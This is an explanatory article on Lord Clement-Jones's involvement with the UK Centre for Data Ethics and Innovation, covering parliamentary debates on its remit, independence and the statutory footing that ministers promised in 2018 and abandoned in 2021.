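# Lord Clement-Jones and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

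## What the Centre was and what a statutory footing would have meant

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was a British government advisory body on the use of data and artificial intelligence. The Chancellor announced it in the Budget of November 2017, and it began work a year later inside the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). In February 2024 the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, and from January 2025 other government teams absorbed it. Ministers could change or close the Centre without an Act of Parliament because no Act had created it.

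Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, argued that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation should have had a statutory footing. An Act would then have fixed its existence, duties and powers, which otherwise rest on a minister's decision. He chaired the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which reported in 2018 and gave the Centre a large part in its plan for AI. He has kept working on data and AI in Parliament since then. The UK Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill Third Marshalled List of Amendments*, for a later bill on data law, opens with one of his amendments.

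### Where the Centre came from

The idea is older than the Budget. The UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018) lists forerunners going back to February 2016, when Nesta, an innovation foundation, proposed a "machine intelligence commission". The Commons Science and Technology Committee and the Royal Statistical Society argued for a data ethics body at about the same time, and the Conservatives included a commitment on data ethics in their 2017 manifesto.

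The closest model came from the Royal Society and the British Academy, the national academies for the sciences and for the humanities and social sciences, which published a joint report, *Data Management and Use*, in June 2017. They argued, in the British Academy's *New governance needed for data use in 21st Century* (2017), that new uses of data make it hard to say which data is sensitive, and that the bodies overseeing data work separately and leave gaps between them. They wanted an independent body to "steward" the whole arrangement while leaving the existing regulators in place. In a later reply to the government's consultation, the two academies recalled that they had asked for a body that was independent of both government and industry and would last long enough for people to come to trust it. Both requirements are hard to reconcile with a committee that a minister can dissolve.

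The UK government's *Autumn Budget 2017* (2017) took up the proposal with a different emphasis, describing the Centre as a "world-first advisory body" whose work will "lay the foundations for AI adoption", in a sentence that also includes an estimate that AI could add 10% to GDP. According to the *Response to the 2017 budget announcement* (2017) by the Nuffield Foundation, a research charity that had supported the academies, their recommendation had "in part led to" the announcement. In a Royal Society letter of 29 November (2017), about a week after the Budget, Professor Ottoline Leyser, who had co-chaired the academies' report, told the chair of the Lords Science and Technology Committee that she understood the new body would start on an interim basis.

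Britain already had an Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, and some peers wanted to make her responsible for ethics too. During the Lords debates on the Data Protection Bill, Lord Stevenson proposed widening her role with a data ethics code. Lord Ashton of Hyde, the minister, refused. *Lords propose a data ethics code of practice*, published by Privacy Laws & Business, reports that he told peers her remit was to give expert advice on applying the law and that "She is not a moral philosopher." The Commissioner seems to have agreed with him. Darren Jones, a Labour MP, said she had told his select committee that the country needed a public debate on the ethics of technology, but that it was not for her to lead it.

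### Remit, money and first projects

On 13 June 2018 Matt Hancock, then Digital Secretary, opened a twelve-week consultation and confirmed Roger Taylor as the Centre's first chair. Taylor had co-founded Dr Foster, a company that manages and analyses health-care data, and had experience at Ofqual, the exams regulator, according to the UK government's *Huge boost to UK’s data capability*. The consultation drew 104 responses, according to the Society for Computers and Law's news item *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation launched* (2018). On 20 November the government published its reply, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), and named the board. Two of its members, Baroness Rock and Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, had sat on the 2018 committee with Lord Clement-Jones.

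The reply gave the Centre three jobs: to study the risks and opportunities in the use of data and AI, to identify good practice (including codes of conduct), and to advise the government on changes to law and regulation. It would not regulate anyone, because ministers thought that Britain already had regulators for the sectors where people use AI and that any new enforcement powers probably belonged with them. This limit was also supported by the academies, who thought organisations might be reluctant to engage with a Centre that could regulate them.

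The pairing of ethics with innovation caused more argument. Some businesses complained that the proposals had too much ethics and too little innovation. Charities and academics doubted whether the Centre could challenge bad practice while keeping close links with industry. The government answered that the two aims support each other, because clear ethical guidelines give companies the confidence to innovate. It also told the Centre to consider, when giving advice, how attractive Britain would remain to investors.

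The UK government's *Tech sector backs British AI industry with multi million pound investment* (2018) describes a "£9 million centre", a modest sum that had to last three years, to 2020–21. In February 2019, Taylor told MPs that he had £2.5 million for the next twelve months and worked two or three days a week (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2019). He thought it over-optimistic to expect a budget of that size to have much effect on public awareness, and said that covering everything the public might reasonably want the Centre to cover would take more money than the government had budgeted.

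The Centre's first two projects were on online targeting and bias in algorithms. The government commissioned both in the 2018 Autumn Budget, after discussions that, according to Taylor, involved the Centre, the Treasury and DCMS. The *Centre for Data Ethics (CDEI) 2 Year Strategy* (2019) sets out the plans. "Online targeting" meant using data about a person, or about similar people, to choose the messages and content that person sees online. The Centre would examine who does this and why, and use public discussions to find out how much of it people accept. The bias project would look at four fields: financial services, local government, recruitment, and crime and justice. Decisions in these fields greatly affect people's lives, and an algorithm could worsen or reduce existing bias. The final reports were due in December 2019 and March 2020.

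### An interim body with a promise attached

The government presented all of this as provisional. In April 2018 it promised to put the permanent Centre on a statutory footing "in due course". In June it said it would do so "as soon as possible", and called the step critical to the Centre's long-term capacity, independence and authority. By November it still intended to legislate "at the earliest appropriate opportunity", but now only once it had the necessary approvals and room in Parliament's timetable.

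The government set up the Centre without legislation because legislating takes time and ministers wanted advice on pressing questions sooner. They also wanted a trial period in which the government could see which of the Centre's functions proved useful and the Centre could work out what powers it lacked. There was strong support among consultation respondents for a statutory footing, and considerable agreement that it should follow an initial phase, although a smaller number feared that a statutory Centre would confuse the regulatory landscape. Respondents agreed much less on what powers the Centre should have, if any.

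The SCL item, published the day after the government's reply, wrongly describes the Centre as already "on a statutory footing". In the reply, the government called the interim Centre "an advisory committee of DCMS" and said the department's civil servants would staff it. Four months later, the Centre described itself as "not a separate legal entity". In February 2019 Taylor still hoped the question of legislation would come up early in 2020, but he would not promise it. In 2021 ministers decided against legislating.

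### What an Act would have changed

Darren Jones had tried to put a data ethics board into law before the Centre had a chair. On 22 March 2018, he moved a new clause that would have required the Secretary of State to appoint an independent one (Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection Bill [Lords] (Eighth sitting) Debate* (2018)). The clause listed the board's functions, several of them very close to the principles in the academies' report. It also required an annual report, which the Secretary of State would have to lay before both Houses, and a code of practice, written with the Information Commissioner, with fines for organisations that ignored it.

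Jones credited the ministers in office with wanting advice on data ethics, but argued that an advisory group inside a department could be ended on the "whim" of a later minister who didn't want the advice, or of the Treasury, which might not want to pay for it. He also worried that the Centre would drift away from ethics, because the early announcements and job advertisements contained more about making Britain the best place for AI businesses. Margot James, the minister, replied that the Centre would provide much of what he was asking for. Jones withdrew the clause but repeated that he wanted the statutory basis.

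A statute would have made the Centre harder to abolish or rename, though Clement-Jones himself said it would not have made the Centre permanent, since no Parliament can bind the next one. A government must normally take legislation through both Houses to abolish or rename a body created by an Act, and members can amend the proposal, delay it and make ministers explain it. A minister can end a departmental committee just by announcing it. A statute would have given the Centre less protection against Treasury budget cuts, because a body can keep its legal existence and still lose most of its funding.

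The Centre's duties were likewise set out in terms of reference, which the government wrote and could rewrite, and it had already done so once before the Centre opened. The June 2018 draft included an expectation that the Centre would "report regularly to Parliament" on whether the regulation of data and AI was adequate. The government dropped this from the November version and provided instead for an annual report to the Secretary of State, who would lay it before Parliament. It considered this a strengthening of the original plan. It also removed the task of setting high-level ethical principles. It is proper for a government to revise a draft after consultation, but if the duties had been in an Act, changing them would have required a vote in Parliament. The Secretary of State again approved the board's new terms for 2021 to 2023 (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2021).

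An Act can set up a body without giving it power to obtain information. In the consultation paper, ministers had raised the possibility of a right to request evidence from businesses, regulators and government departments, which they said might need separate legislation. Meanwhile, the Centre depended on voluntary cooperation. Jones asked Taylor what powers he had if the Department for Work and Pensions refused to cooperate. "None," Taylor said, apart from being able to say publicly that it had refused.

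Jones was thinking of a case in which academics tried to review the ethics of one police force's predictive software. The suppliers insisted on commercial secrecy, and the reviewers received documents with essentially everything blacked out. Taylor's remedy was for the Centre to work alongside regulators that do have legal powers, such as the Information Commissioner's Office, which could demand the evidence while the Centre tested what the public would accept. That arrangement is sensible where a willing regulator has the right powers. The academies had suggested that, if experience showed the need, Parliament could oblige regulators to consult the Centre and take account of its recommendations, much as the Digital Economy Act 2017 requires public bodies to consult the Office for National Statistics before they change how they collect data.

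The Centre's chair was accountable to the Secretary of State and had to agree each year's programme of work with the minister, and its budget came through DCMS. The Centre's checklist for choosing projects included how far the work would "align with DCMS and wider government priorities". The government promised to respond to substantive recommendations within six months, which was quicker than the annual reply it had first proposed. Taylor described this to MPs as a requirement on the Secretary of State, but the government had set it for itself, and no Act held a later minister to it. He told them that whether the Centre should report to Parliament instead was a question for when legislation came.

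When Vicky Ford, a Conservative MP, asked Taylor what a statutory footing would change, he said he did not think it would make "the blindest bit of difference", because the board would act independently anyway and could only advise. He agreed, when Ford pressed him, that law is the right place to secure an advisory body's independence, but he did not expect the lack of a statutory footing to matter in practice.

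Taylor may well have been right to be confident in his board's independence in 2019. Several of its members were used to telling governments unwelcome things, and he told the MPs that he would criticise ministers if they ignored him. But he also told them that, until there was a statute, the board's independence depended on how its members behaved, and the Secretary of State appointed those members. Taylor's confidence in his own board did not address Jones's worry about future ministers.

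## 2018: what the Lords committee asked of the Centre

The Lords appointed the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in June 2017, and the Chancellor announced the Centre that November. When Lord Clement-Jones and his colleagues wrote their report, the Centre had a name and a budget but no chair and no settled work. The committee published *AI in the UK* (2018) on 16 April, with 74 recommendations on subjects from visas for researchers to autonomous weapons. Nine of them concern the Centre, according to the UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018).

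Matt Hancock, then the digital minister, had told the committee that the Centre would develop an ethical framework with experts, make the public case for the technology, recommend changes in policy, promote standards for the use of data and develop "data trusts". He wanted to keep this work separate from the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science and AI, so that the Institute could take sponsorship from companies and do research for them. The committee thought the remit "potentially challenging" for a new organisation, and Hancock said he did not want to start the Centre off by trying to "boil the ocean". The committee still gave the Centre more to do, and marked two of its requests as urgent.

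### Data, intelligible AI and misuse

Four of the nine recommendations (4, 7, 9 and 10) are about data. A data trust is an agreed framework for sharing data between organisations, in which each party has defined rights and responsibilities. For instance, a hospital and a software company could use one to agree which records the company may use and for what. Dame Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti proposed the idea in their October 2017 review of the British AI industry, describing a data trust as a repeatable set of arrangements rather than a legal institution. The government adopted the idea and expected the Centre to develop the trusts with industry. The committee objected that, as the plans stood, people whose data went into a trust would have no say in what happened to it. It wanted them to be represented, perhaps through regular consultation or appointed representatives.

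The committee also asked the Centre for guidance on releasing public data. The committee's model was Transport for London, which offers its data through a single access point, with conditions and privacy controls. It also wanted the Centre to look urgently at Open Banking, which since January 2018 had required British banks to let customers share their financial data with other companies, such as the makers of budgeting apps. The committee thought similar schemes might work outside finance.

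The remaining data recommendation was mostly for the Information Commissioner's Office. Witnesses had complained that public bodies were striking one-off deals with companies and not getting good value for the taxpayer. The committee wanted the Commissioner's office to work with the Centre on data trusts and to help write guidance on what public data is worth. It also wanted the Commissioner's office, not the Centre, to have the power to review significant data contracts.

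In Recommendation 13, the committee held that nobody should deploy an AI system that substantially affects a person's life unless the system can produce a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. It accepted that this might delay some uses of deep neural networks, because even their developers cannot always tell which factors led to a decision. It asked the Centre to consult the Turing Institute, standards bodies and other experts, and then write guidance on the requirement. Companies would adopt the guidance and agree standards for their own industries.

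The committee asked much less of the Centre on the misuse of research (recommendation 57). It said the Centre and the Turing Institute were "well placed" to advise researchers on how others might misuse their work. It wanted firmer action from universities and research councils, which it said should withhold funding until applicants had shown that they had considered misuse.

### An AI code in place of a regulator

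The committee decided against a blanket law on AI and did not propose a new regulator. Some witnesses had wanted one, including Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, which called for a supervisory body to examine AI technology and algorithms. Javier Ruiz Diaz of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, replied that such a body might overlap with many others and that it would be better to teach existing regulators about AI. Jerry Fishenden, a visiting professor at the University of Surrey, pointed out that companies could escape an AI-only law by no longer calling their products AI. The committee noticed that few witnesses had a clear idea of what specific regulation to consider. It concluded that existing regulators should stay in charge of their own sectors, while the Office for AI, a new unit of civil servants, worked with the Centre to find any gaps in regulation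 (recommendation 68).

The AI code (recommendation 74) was probably the largest task the committee proposed for the Centre. IBM, Sage and other companies had already announced ethical principles, and the committee worried that these would become box-ticking exercises. When it asked Timothy Lanfear of the chipmaker Nvidia how his company ensured staff followed its principles, he struggled to answer. Mike Lynch, a technology entrepreneur, argued that voluntary measures could not work, because people did not agree on what was acceptable, and that only law would work.

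The committee chose to begin with a voluntary code for public and private organisations. The Centre would draw up and promote the code with help from the Turing Institute and the AI Council, a new industry-led body. The code would include checklists for people who design and use AI, and duties for organisations, including a duty to consider setting up an ethics board. It could "in time" become the basis for statutory regulation, if necessary.

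The committee suggested five principles to start from. AI should serve the common good. It should be intelligible and fair. Nobody should use it to reduce people's data rights or privacy. Citizens should have a right to the education they need to flourish alongside it. No AI should ever have autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. These principles got most of the attention on publication day. The UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018) lists all five and includes a statement from Lord Clement-Jones that adopting them would help reduce the risks of AI. Neither his statement nor the summary of recommendations mentions the Centre.

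The committee also suggested that "an appropriate organisation, such as the Centre", could check that organisations kept to the code after signing up, advise those that fell short, and in extreme cases withdraw its "seal of approval". This is close to what a regulator does, although the seal would have been voluntary and losing it would have been the only penalty.

But the committee was wary of the Centre becoming a regulator. Hancock had told it that the Centre "will not be a regulatory body", but he had also held up the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, a fertility regulator set up by a 1990 Act of Parliament, as an example. In January 2018, the government's advertisement for a chair had promised the Centre a statutory footing "in due course". The committee thought that Hancock's example and this promise together suggested something not very different from a regulator, and warned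 the government not to create one "inadvertently". It added that the plans could serve as a blueprint for a regulator if Britain ever needed one.

Here the committee treated having a statutory basis and having power over others as the same thing, but Parliament can create an advisory body by Act without giving it power over anyone. The committee did not ask for a statutory footing in any of its nine recommendations. The government promised a law in 2018, and the committee's main comment on that promise was a warning.

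### Too many new bodies

Within a few months, ministers had announced the Centre, the AI Council and the Office for AI, and had made the Turing Institute the national research centre for AI. Before these announcements, Nicola Perrin, a witness, had asked the committee to make clear what was needed and not to suggest "yet another new body". The committee took her advice and proposed no body of its own. An appendix to its report divides the work among the four bodies that existed or were planned.

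In recommendation 65, the committee also recommended that the Office for AI coordinate the Centre, the Council, the Institute and the GovTech Catalyst, a scheme that pays companies to work on public-sector problems. The new AI bodies would agree their work programmes with one another every quarter and take account of what regulators such as the Competition and Markets Authority were doing. The committee asked for a single national policy framework and for clarity about which Cabinet minister was responsible for it. It said members of the public should know where to take complaints about AI that did not concern data.

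Michael Veale, a researcher at University College London, was still doubtful. "With those bodies, you wonder if they're spreading too thinly," he said in WIRED UK's *Lords warn of 'big five' data grabs and ethical failures in AI report* (2018). Quarterly agreement would have reduced duplication, but it would not have given the Centre more staff or money. It might also have reduced the Centre's freedom, because the coordinator was a team of civil servants who reported to ministers.

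### The government's reply in June

The government published its reply on 28 June on its web page *AI in the UK* (2018). In it, the government said it would "soon" launch the consultation on the Centre, although Hancock had opened it two weeks earlier. The government explained that it had answered the nine recommendations only in part or left them out because of that consultation. It welcomed them and called them an "invaluable contribution" to the Centre's development and first work programme, but committed itself to little.

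The government agreed outright with the committee on regulation, and said that the Centre and the Office for AI would support a group of ministers who were looking for where the rules needed to change. On data trusts, it promised to consider how to represent the people concerned. It pointed to a separate Smart Data Review for lessons from Open Banking, which left it unclear what the Centre would add.

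The government disagreed with the committee on intelligible AI. It thought too much emphasis on transparency could put people off using AI, and the health department feared the committee's standard would disrupt existing work, since many of the most important medical uses would rely on deep learning. The department preferred to explain individual decisions by other means, such as showing how much weight an algorithm gave to each input. If the Centre had written the guidance the committee wanted, it would have been explaining a requirement that the government did not fully accept.

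The recommendation for an AI code received the weakest reply. It consists of two general paragraphs about "emerging" themes and measures that the Centre would identify, both repeated word for word at the end of the document. Ministers did not say there whether they wanted a code at all. They could have done so, even though it made sense to hold back a detailed work programme while consulting on what the Centre was for.

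The government gave the Centre some work that the committee had not requested. The Centre would consider the results of research on how public bodies should buy AI. It would also work with the Office for AI and the AI Council on who is liable when an AI system causes harm, and the three would involve the Law Commission where appropriate.

### Lord Clement-Jones's questions in November

The Lords debated the committee's report on 19 November 2018. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018), Lord Clement-Jones called the government's response "a mixed scorecard". He counted the Centre's new chair, the consultation and the planned studies of bias and targeting among the good signs. He was less sure that the Centre would have the resources it needed or would "deliver a national ethical framework". He also reminded the House that his committee had not suggested a new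 regulator, because ensuring ethical behaviour was a job for existing ones such as the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom, the communications regulator. He did not mention the idea that the Centre might police the code.

The UK government published its plans for the Centre the next day, and on 21 November Lord Ashton of Hyde, a DCMS minister, repeated its statement on them to the Lords. Lord Clement-Jones, who had read the plans by then, shared "the enthusiasm for the centre's creation", praised the board, and trusted that its two members from his committee would "keep the flame of our conclusions alive". He then asked so many questions that he expected the minister to answer by letter.

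He asked who an independent body would be accountable to. Ashton confirmed it would answer to the Secretary of State for DCMS, who would agree its work plan, but said the minister would not control what it said. The six-month deadline for a government reply would apply to every department, including health and defence.

Lord Clement-Jones also asked whether the Centre would produce its own ethics framework for use across many sectors and promote it abroad. This was the closest he came to asking about the AI code, and Ashton did not answer in the chamber. The government's newly published plans no longer included the task of setting high-level ethical principles, which suggested that the answer was no.

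Lord Clement-Jones asked if the Centre's study of bias would look at ways of auditing algorithms. "It absolutely might," Ashton said, but he thought that telling the Centre exactly what to consider would compromise its independence. Lord Clement-Jones also called coordination one of his committee's big concerns. Ashton expected the Centre to write memorandums of understanding with bodies such as the AI Council, which left it to coordinate the many organisations in the field, a job the committee had wanted the Office for AI to do. Ashton expected the £9 million to be enough, but accepted that the government would have to provide "adequate resources to do an adequate job".

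Lord Stevenson, speaking for Labour, asked the most pointed questions about independence. He traced the Centre to amendments that he and others had proposed to the Data Protection Bill, with the fertility regulator as their model. In his response to the UK government's statement, he asked how independent a department's advisory committee could be in practice, and found it "a bit worrying" that the government would probably judge the Centre's success. He also asked whether the Centre could request information, given how hard it is to get any from the big international technology companies. Ashton knew of no such power, and said the government could look at this when it legislated.

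Lord Clement-Jones did not press for the statute that day. "It will eventually be statutory," he said, before asking about accountability. He had reason to be confident, because Ashton himself had promised the Lords a statute in April (Hansard, 2018). In November Ashton said the government still intended to legislate, but the law would now have to wait until it had dealt with the overlaps between bodies as well as seen the Centre at work. Ashton defended setting up the Centre before legislating by comparing AI with fertility treatment, where much of the ethical debate took place before the science was in use. AI was already in use, he said, and the government wanted to "get things going".

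## 2019 to 2022: the promised law is dropped

In November 2018 ministers said they would legislate for the Centre once they had seen it at work. By the end of 2020 the Centre had published both of its commissioned reviews and a wide survey of AI in Britain, and its chair was among those asking for the law. In September 2021 the government said it no longer planned to legislate.

### What the interim Centre produced

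The review of online targeting came first. The Centre brought groups of people together, explained how targeting worked and asked what they found acceptable. It then recommended more transparency from the big technology companies, according to Policy Connect (2020), which runs cross-party groups in Parliament.

The review of bias in algorithmic decisions was due in March 2020, but in October Taylor still described it to peers as work in progress (House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020)). It dealt with significant decisions about individuals and with the problem of choosing among many definitions of bias, which better programming alone will not solve. Taylor said that an organisation will always find its algorithm failing one measure or another. For example, a recruitment tool might shortlist men and women at the same rate but still overlook good candidates of one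 sex more often. The employer has to choose between measures and be open about the choice.

The AI Barometer, published in June 2020, was broader. The Centre drew it up with regulators, companies and civil society groups. It covered the opportunities and risks of AI in five areas: finance, energy and utilities, criminal justice, online and social media, and health and social care. Taylor picked out three obstacles to using AI ethically. Organisations did not know what the public would accept, struggled to get good data and skilled staff, and were unsure how the law applied to them. He thought some areas, such as social media, needed new law, but that much more often the problem was uncertainty about how to apply existing law.

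In its National Data Strategy of September 2020, the government committed to piloting ways of showing the public how it used algorithms, and it brought in the Centre to help. The Centre then worked with the Central Digital and Data Office, a new government team, to develop the algorithmic transparency standard, a common way for public bodies to publish information about the algorithmic tools they use.

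The Centre did all this without a statute, which supports Taylor's view in 2019 that the lack of one would matter little in practice. But some of this work involved advising on how the government, which funded the Centre, used algorithms. The bias review covered policing and local councils, and the transparency standard applied to the public sector.

### Who wanted the law in 2020

Taylor himself had changed his position by 5 February 2020, when he spoke to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Data Analytics, an informal group of MPs and peers. Policy Connect reports that he stressed the importance of a statutory footing and called the Centre a "meta-regulator".

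This is easier to reconcile with what Taylor had told MPs in 2019 if he was thinking about the Centre's powers. When Daniel Zeichner, the MP chairing the session, asked where the Centre would sit in Whitehall, Taylor answered that statutory status would also give it the opportunity to inquire into various subjects. At the time, the Centre could not make a department cooperate, but he maintained that it would challenge the government where appropriate.

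Five days later the Committee on Standards in Public Life (2020), which advises the Prime Minister on ethical standards, endorsed the plan to make the Centre an independent statutory body in a report on AI in the public sector. It was concerned that safeguards were uneven. Healthcare practitioners had told it that medicine already had a system for testing new technology, and experts in medical AI expected AI to fit into that system. Police forces had no such system and were buying predictive software and facial recognition without a clear process for evaluating either. The committee thought most of the public sector was closer to policing than to medicine in this respect.

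Some of the committee's witnesses wanted a new statutory body, modelled on the fertility regulator, with a role in licensing AI. Lord Sales, a Supreme Court judge, had called for an expert commission on algorithms. The committee rejected a new regulator in *AI and Public Standards* because it would overlap with the existing ones, but it doubted that those regulators could manage without expert help. It proposed a "regulatory assurance body" to advise them and the government and to look for gaps in the rules. This body would have no power to regulate, but it would need full independence from government to advise without political interference.

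The committee thought the Centre had many of the skills for this job. It supported a statutory footing to safeguard the Centre's independence, a clearer argument than the 2018 committee had made. It also complained that the Centre's roles and functions "remain unclear", and said the government should "act swiftly to clarify the overall purpose of CDEI" before legislating. That order was sensible, since an Act has to say what a body is for, but it also gave ministers a reason to wait.

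In the autumn the government consulted on the matter. The *UK National Data Strategy consultation* (2021) proposed three functions for the Centre: monitoring AI, working in partnership with other organisations, and piloting and testing possible "interventions in the tech landscape". Respondents could mark how far they agreed with these on a five-point scale. In 2018 the UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation government response to consultation* had included terms of reference for what it called the Centre's "initial, pre-statutory form". Now the government's only question about the law was an open one, on how a change to statutory status would help the Centre do its job. Policy Connect was among those that supported a statutory footing.

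### The October 2020 hearings

While that consultation was open, the House of Lords Liaison Committee, which oversees the Lords' other committees, returned to the 2018 report on AI. This was the first use of its new procedure for following up old recommendations. Lord Clement-Jones and four other members of the 2018 committee joined the Liaison Committee for hearings on 14 October.

Nobody asked Taylor about a statute for the Centre when he gave evidence that morning. Lord Clement-Jones asked instead where the Regulatory Horizons Council fitted in. The government had recently set up the Council to look at whether regulation needs to change for new technologies of every kind. Taylor said it was not duplicating the Centre's work, but conceded "a very clear overlap" where regulation and AI met, which the two bodies were managing by talking to each other. He added that most governance takes place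 inside organisations, so the Centre was also interested in how they audit their own systems. The Centre was working on this with local councils, including Bristol.

Carly Kind, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, said members of the public had repeatedly told the institute that their trust in a technology depended on oversight from outside the organisation that built or used it. This bears more directly on the Centre's independence. Kind also thought ministers were talking much less about leading the world in ethical AI than they had a year before.

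The ministers appeared after her. Lord Hollick, another member of the 2018 committee, asked whether government, industry and academia needed a framework for ethical AI and, if so, whether that framework should be statutory. Caroline Dinenage, the digital minister, replied that the legal instruments were "sufficient for now", and cited data protection law and the duty on public bodies to consider equality (House of Lords Liaison Committee). Nobody asked the ministers about the Centre's own legal status either. Lord Clement-Jones asked them whether the government needed stronger ways to make its own departments follow its guidance on data ethics and on buying AI. An official answered that the guidance was still fairly new.

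### The follow-up report and the government's reply

The Liaison Committee published *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency* on 18 December 2020. According to the UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020), the report's main conclusions were that the government should coordinate its AI policy better and that it was time to move from deciding on ethical principles to building them into AI. The second conclusion shows that the debate had moved on since 2018, when the committee wanted the Centre to draw up an AI code. By Kind's count, organisations had published about a hundred sets of ethical principles since the first inquiry began.

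The 2020 follow-up report therefore recommended that the Centre produce national standards in two frameworks. One would cover the ethical development of AI, including prejudice and bias, and the other its ethical use by policymakers and businesses. The risks differ between the two stages. A developer might train a system on unrepresentative records, for instance, while a council might use a sound system for a decision it was not designed to make. According to the report, the standards would make clear to developers, businesses applying AI and consumers what to expect in practice.

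Under the report, the Centre would also lead discussion of ethical AI at home and abroad, and "should not be afraid to challenge" unethical uses by other governments or organisations. It would work with the Office for AI and the Information Commissioner's Office to help regulators understand risk, and would contribute to a training course for regulators' staff, to be ready by July 2021. The report also called for a Cabinet committee on AI and a five-year strategy, which would cover whether the existing bodies and their remits were sufficient.

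The ministers replied to Lord Clement-Jones on 22 February 2021 in the UK government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. They neither accepted nor rejected the two frameworks. They listed existing guidance for the public sector and said that the government "is considering what the Centre for Data Ethics' future functions should be", a statement they repeated in their answer on regulators. They mentioned the Centre's new report on bias and promised to respond to its recommendations "in due course", but did not repeat the six-month deadline the government had set itself in 2018.

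The Committee on Standards in Public Life waited longer for a reply, until May 2021. DCMS's *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life’s 2020 Report* (2021) confirmed that the consultation had covered statutory status. It also said that officials would send ministers advice on the Centre's functions and governance "in April 2021", although that month had already passed. The committee had wanted the Centre to look for gaps in regulation. On this, the department pointed first to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which the competition, data protection and communications regulators had set up themselves, and then to a working group of 32 regulators and other bodies that included the Centre. Other bodies were thus taking over at least part of the advisory role for which the committee had thought independence essential.

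The government published its response to the data strategy consultation, which drew 282 written submissions, in the same month. It said that ministers were recruiting a new chair and a "refreshed" board, and that more detail on the Centre would follow (Computer Weekly's *Government response to National Data Strategy consultation*). CDEI's *Supporting new approaches to enable trustworthy data sharing and improve data access* (2021) also said that DCMS would say more about the Centre's functions and statutory status "in the coming period". Taylor's term ended that June, before ministers had announced a decision.

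### The statement of 10 September 2021

John Whittingdale, the minister for media and data, announced the decision in a written statement, and the government repeated it in the Lords the same day. He said it was based on an internal review of the Centre's first two years and the public's answers to the consultation. These showed, he said, that organisations needed more active support to use data responsibly while still innovating. He added that the Centre was well placed to provide this support and that doing so would now be its priority.

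Whittingdale described the Centre's "primary role" as "operationalising government's data and AI policy", which means turning policy into something organisations can use. The Centre would work with public bodies and companies to test ways of governing data and AI, and would remove barriers to innovation. It would also work out what words such as "transparency" and "accountability" require in practice. It was already running pilots in local government, transport, online safety, recruitment and social care. He expected the work to build public trust and make British technology and research more competitive.

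The government considered the Centre's status as an expert committee "adequate" given its "new objectives and activities", and was not planning a statutory footing "at this time". The Centre would not have to report to Parliament separately from DCMS, and Parliament could scrutinise it in the same way as the department's other work. Parliament therefore lost the annual report promised in 2018 as well as the promised Act.

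Whittingdale also changed the board. Several members stayed, including the deputy chair, Edwina Dunn, who became interim chair while the search for a permanent one continued. The new members included Rumman Chowdhury of Twitter, Martin Hosken of the software company VMware and Jessica Lennard of Visa, according to techUK, the technology trade association. In *Enabling trustworthy innovation to thrive in the UK* (2021), the Centre welcomed the announcement and said that much of its research had directly informed government policy.

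The statement contains a sound argument. A team that carries out ministers' policy needs much less protection from them than an adviser that may have to criticise them. The Centre had also been doing practical work before the statement. As he left, Taylor (2021), in *Reflections from Roger Taylor*, had called its work with public and private partners less obvious than its big reports but "just as important".

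The government's reasoning is weak because of the order of its decisions. In 2018 it wanted a statute partly to protect the Centre's independence. In 2021 it gave the Centre a role that required less independence, then found that the Centre's existing status suited that role. The Committee on Standards in Public Life had asked ministers to clarify the Centre's purpose so that they could legislate, but ministers used the clarified purpose as their reason not to legislate.

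Whittingdale did not say what respondents had told the government about statutory status, or whether the internal review had considered the Centre's independence. He also did not explain how a body whose main job was to deliver government policy would win the trust of people who, as Kind had told the Lords, wanted outside oversight. Members could not ask him about this in debate, as peers could with Lord Ashton in November 2018, because he made his statement in writing.

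### Lord Clement-Jones in May 2022

The Lords did not debate the 2020 follow-up report until 25 May 2022, eight months after the statement. Lord Clement-Jones opened the debate and said that the report had "highlighted an important advisory role" for the Centre and "urged that it be placed on a statutory footing" (Parallel Parliament (2022)).

The government reprinted the report's recommendations on ethics, regulation and coordination in its reply, and that call is not among them. They cover the standards the Centre should provide and the help it should give with training regulators, but not its legal status. The call may appear in the discussion leading up to the recommendations, which the government did not reprint. If it does not, Clement-Jones was attributing to the report a view that he himself held by then. He had not pressed for a statute when he questioned Lord Ashton in November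 2018, or raised the matter with Taylor or the ministers in October 2020.

He did not mention the September statement in his speech. He spent more time on enforcement. He welcomed the algorithmic transparency standard as far as it went, but could see no mechanism to make central or local government comply with it and "little transparency in the form of a public register". He said the Home Office seemed to be "still a law unto itself". Ministers had published guidelines on buying AI and then left them out of the Procurement Bill, which the House was debating that afternoon. He wanted a mechanism for coordination and compliance "at the highest level" of government. A statute for the Centre would have provided this only if it had also given the Centre the power to check on departments.

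Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay replied for the government and described several of the Centre's projects, as Parallel Parliament's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)* (2022) records. The Centre had published a survey tracking public attitudes to data and a "road map" for AI assurance, the checks an organisation can use to show that its systems behave acceptably. It was planning a prize competition with the United States for technologies that let people use data without exposing anyone's private details. It had also spent a year helping the Ministry of Defence write ethical principles for military AI. On regulation, Lord Parkinson promised a white paper later that year and said the government was considering a set of principles to apply across all sectors, but he did not mention a statutory footing for the Centre.

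In closing, Lord Clement-Jones complimented the minister on "a very elegant fist" of a reply, but added that "we want stronger meat in response on almost every occasion". He did not return to the Centre's legal status, though he referred to its defence work without naming the Centre. The Ministry of Defence might be developing "some splendid principles of which we will all approve", he said, but what mattered was what was happening on the ground.

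## 2023 to 2026: the board ends, the name changes and the unit is absorbed

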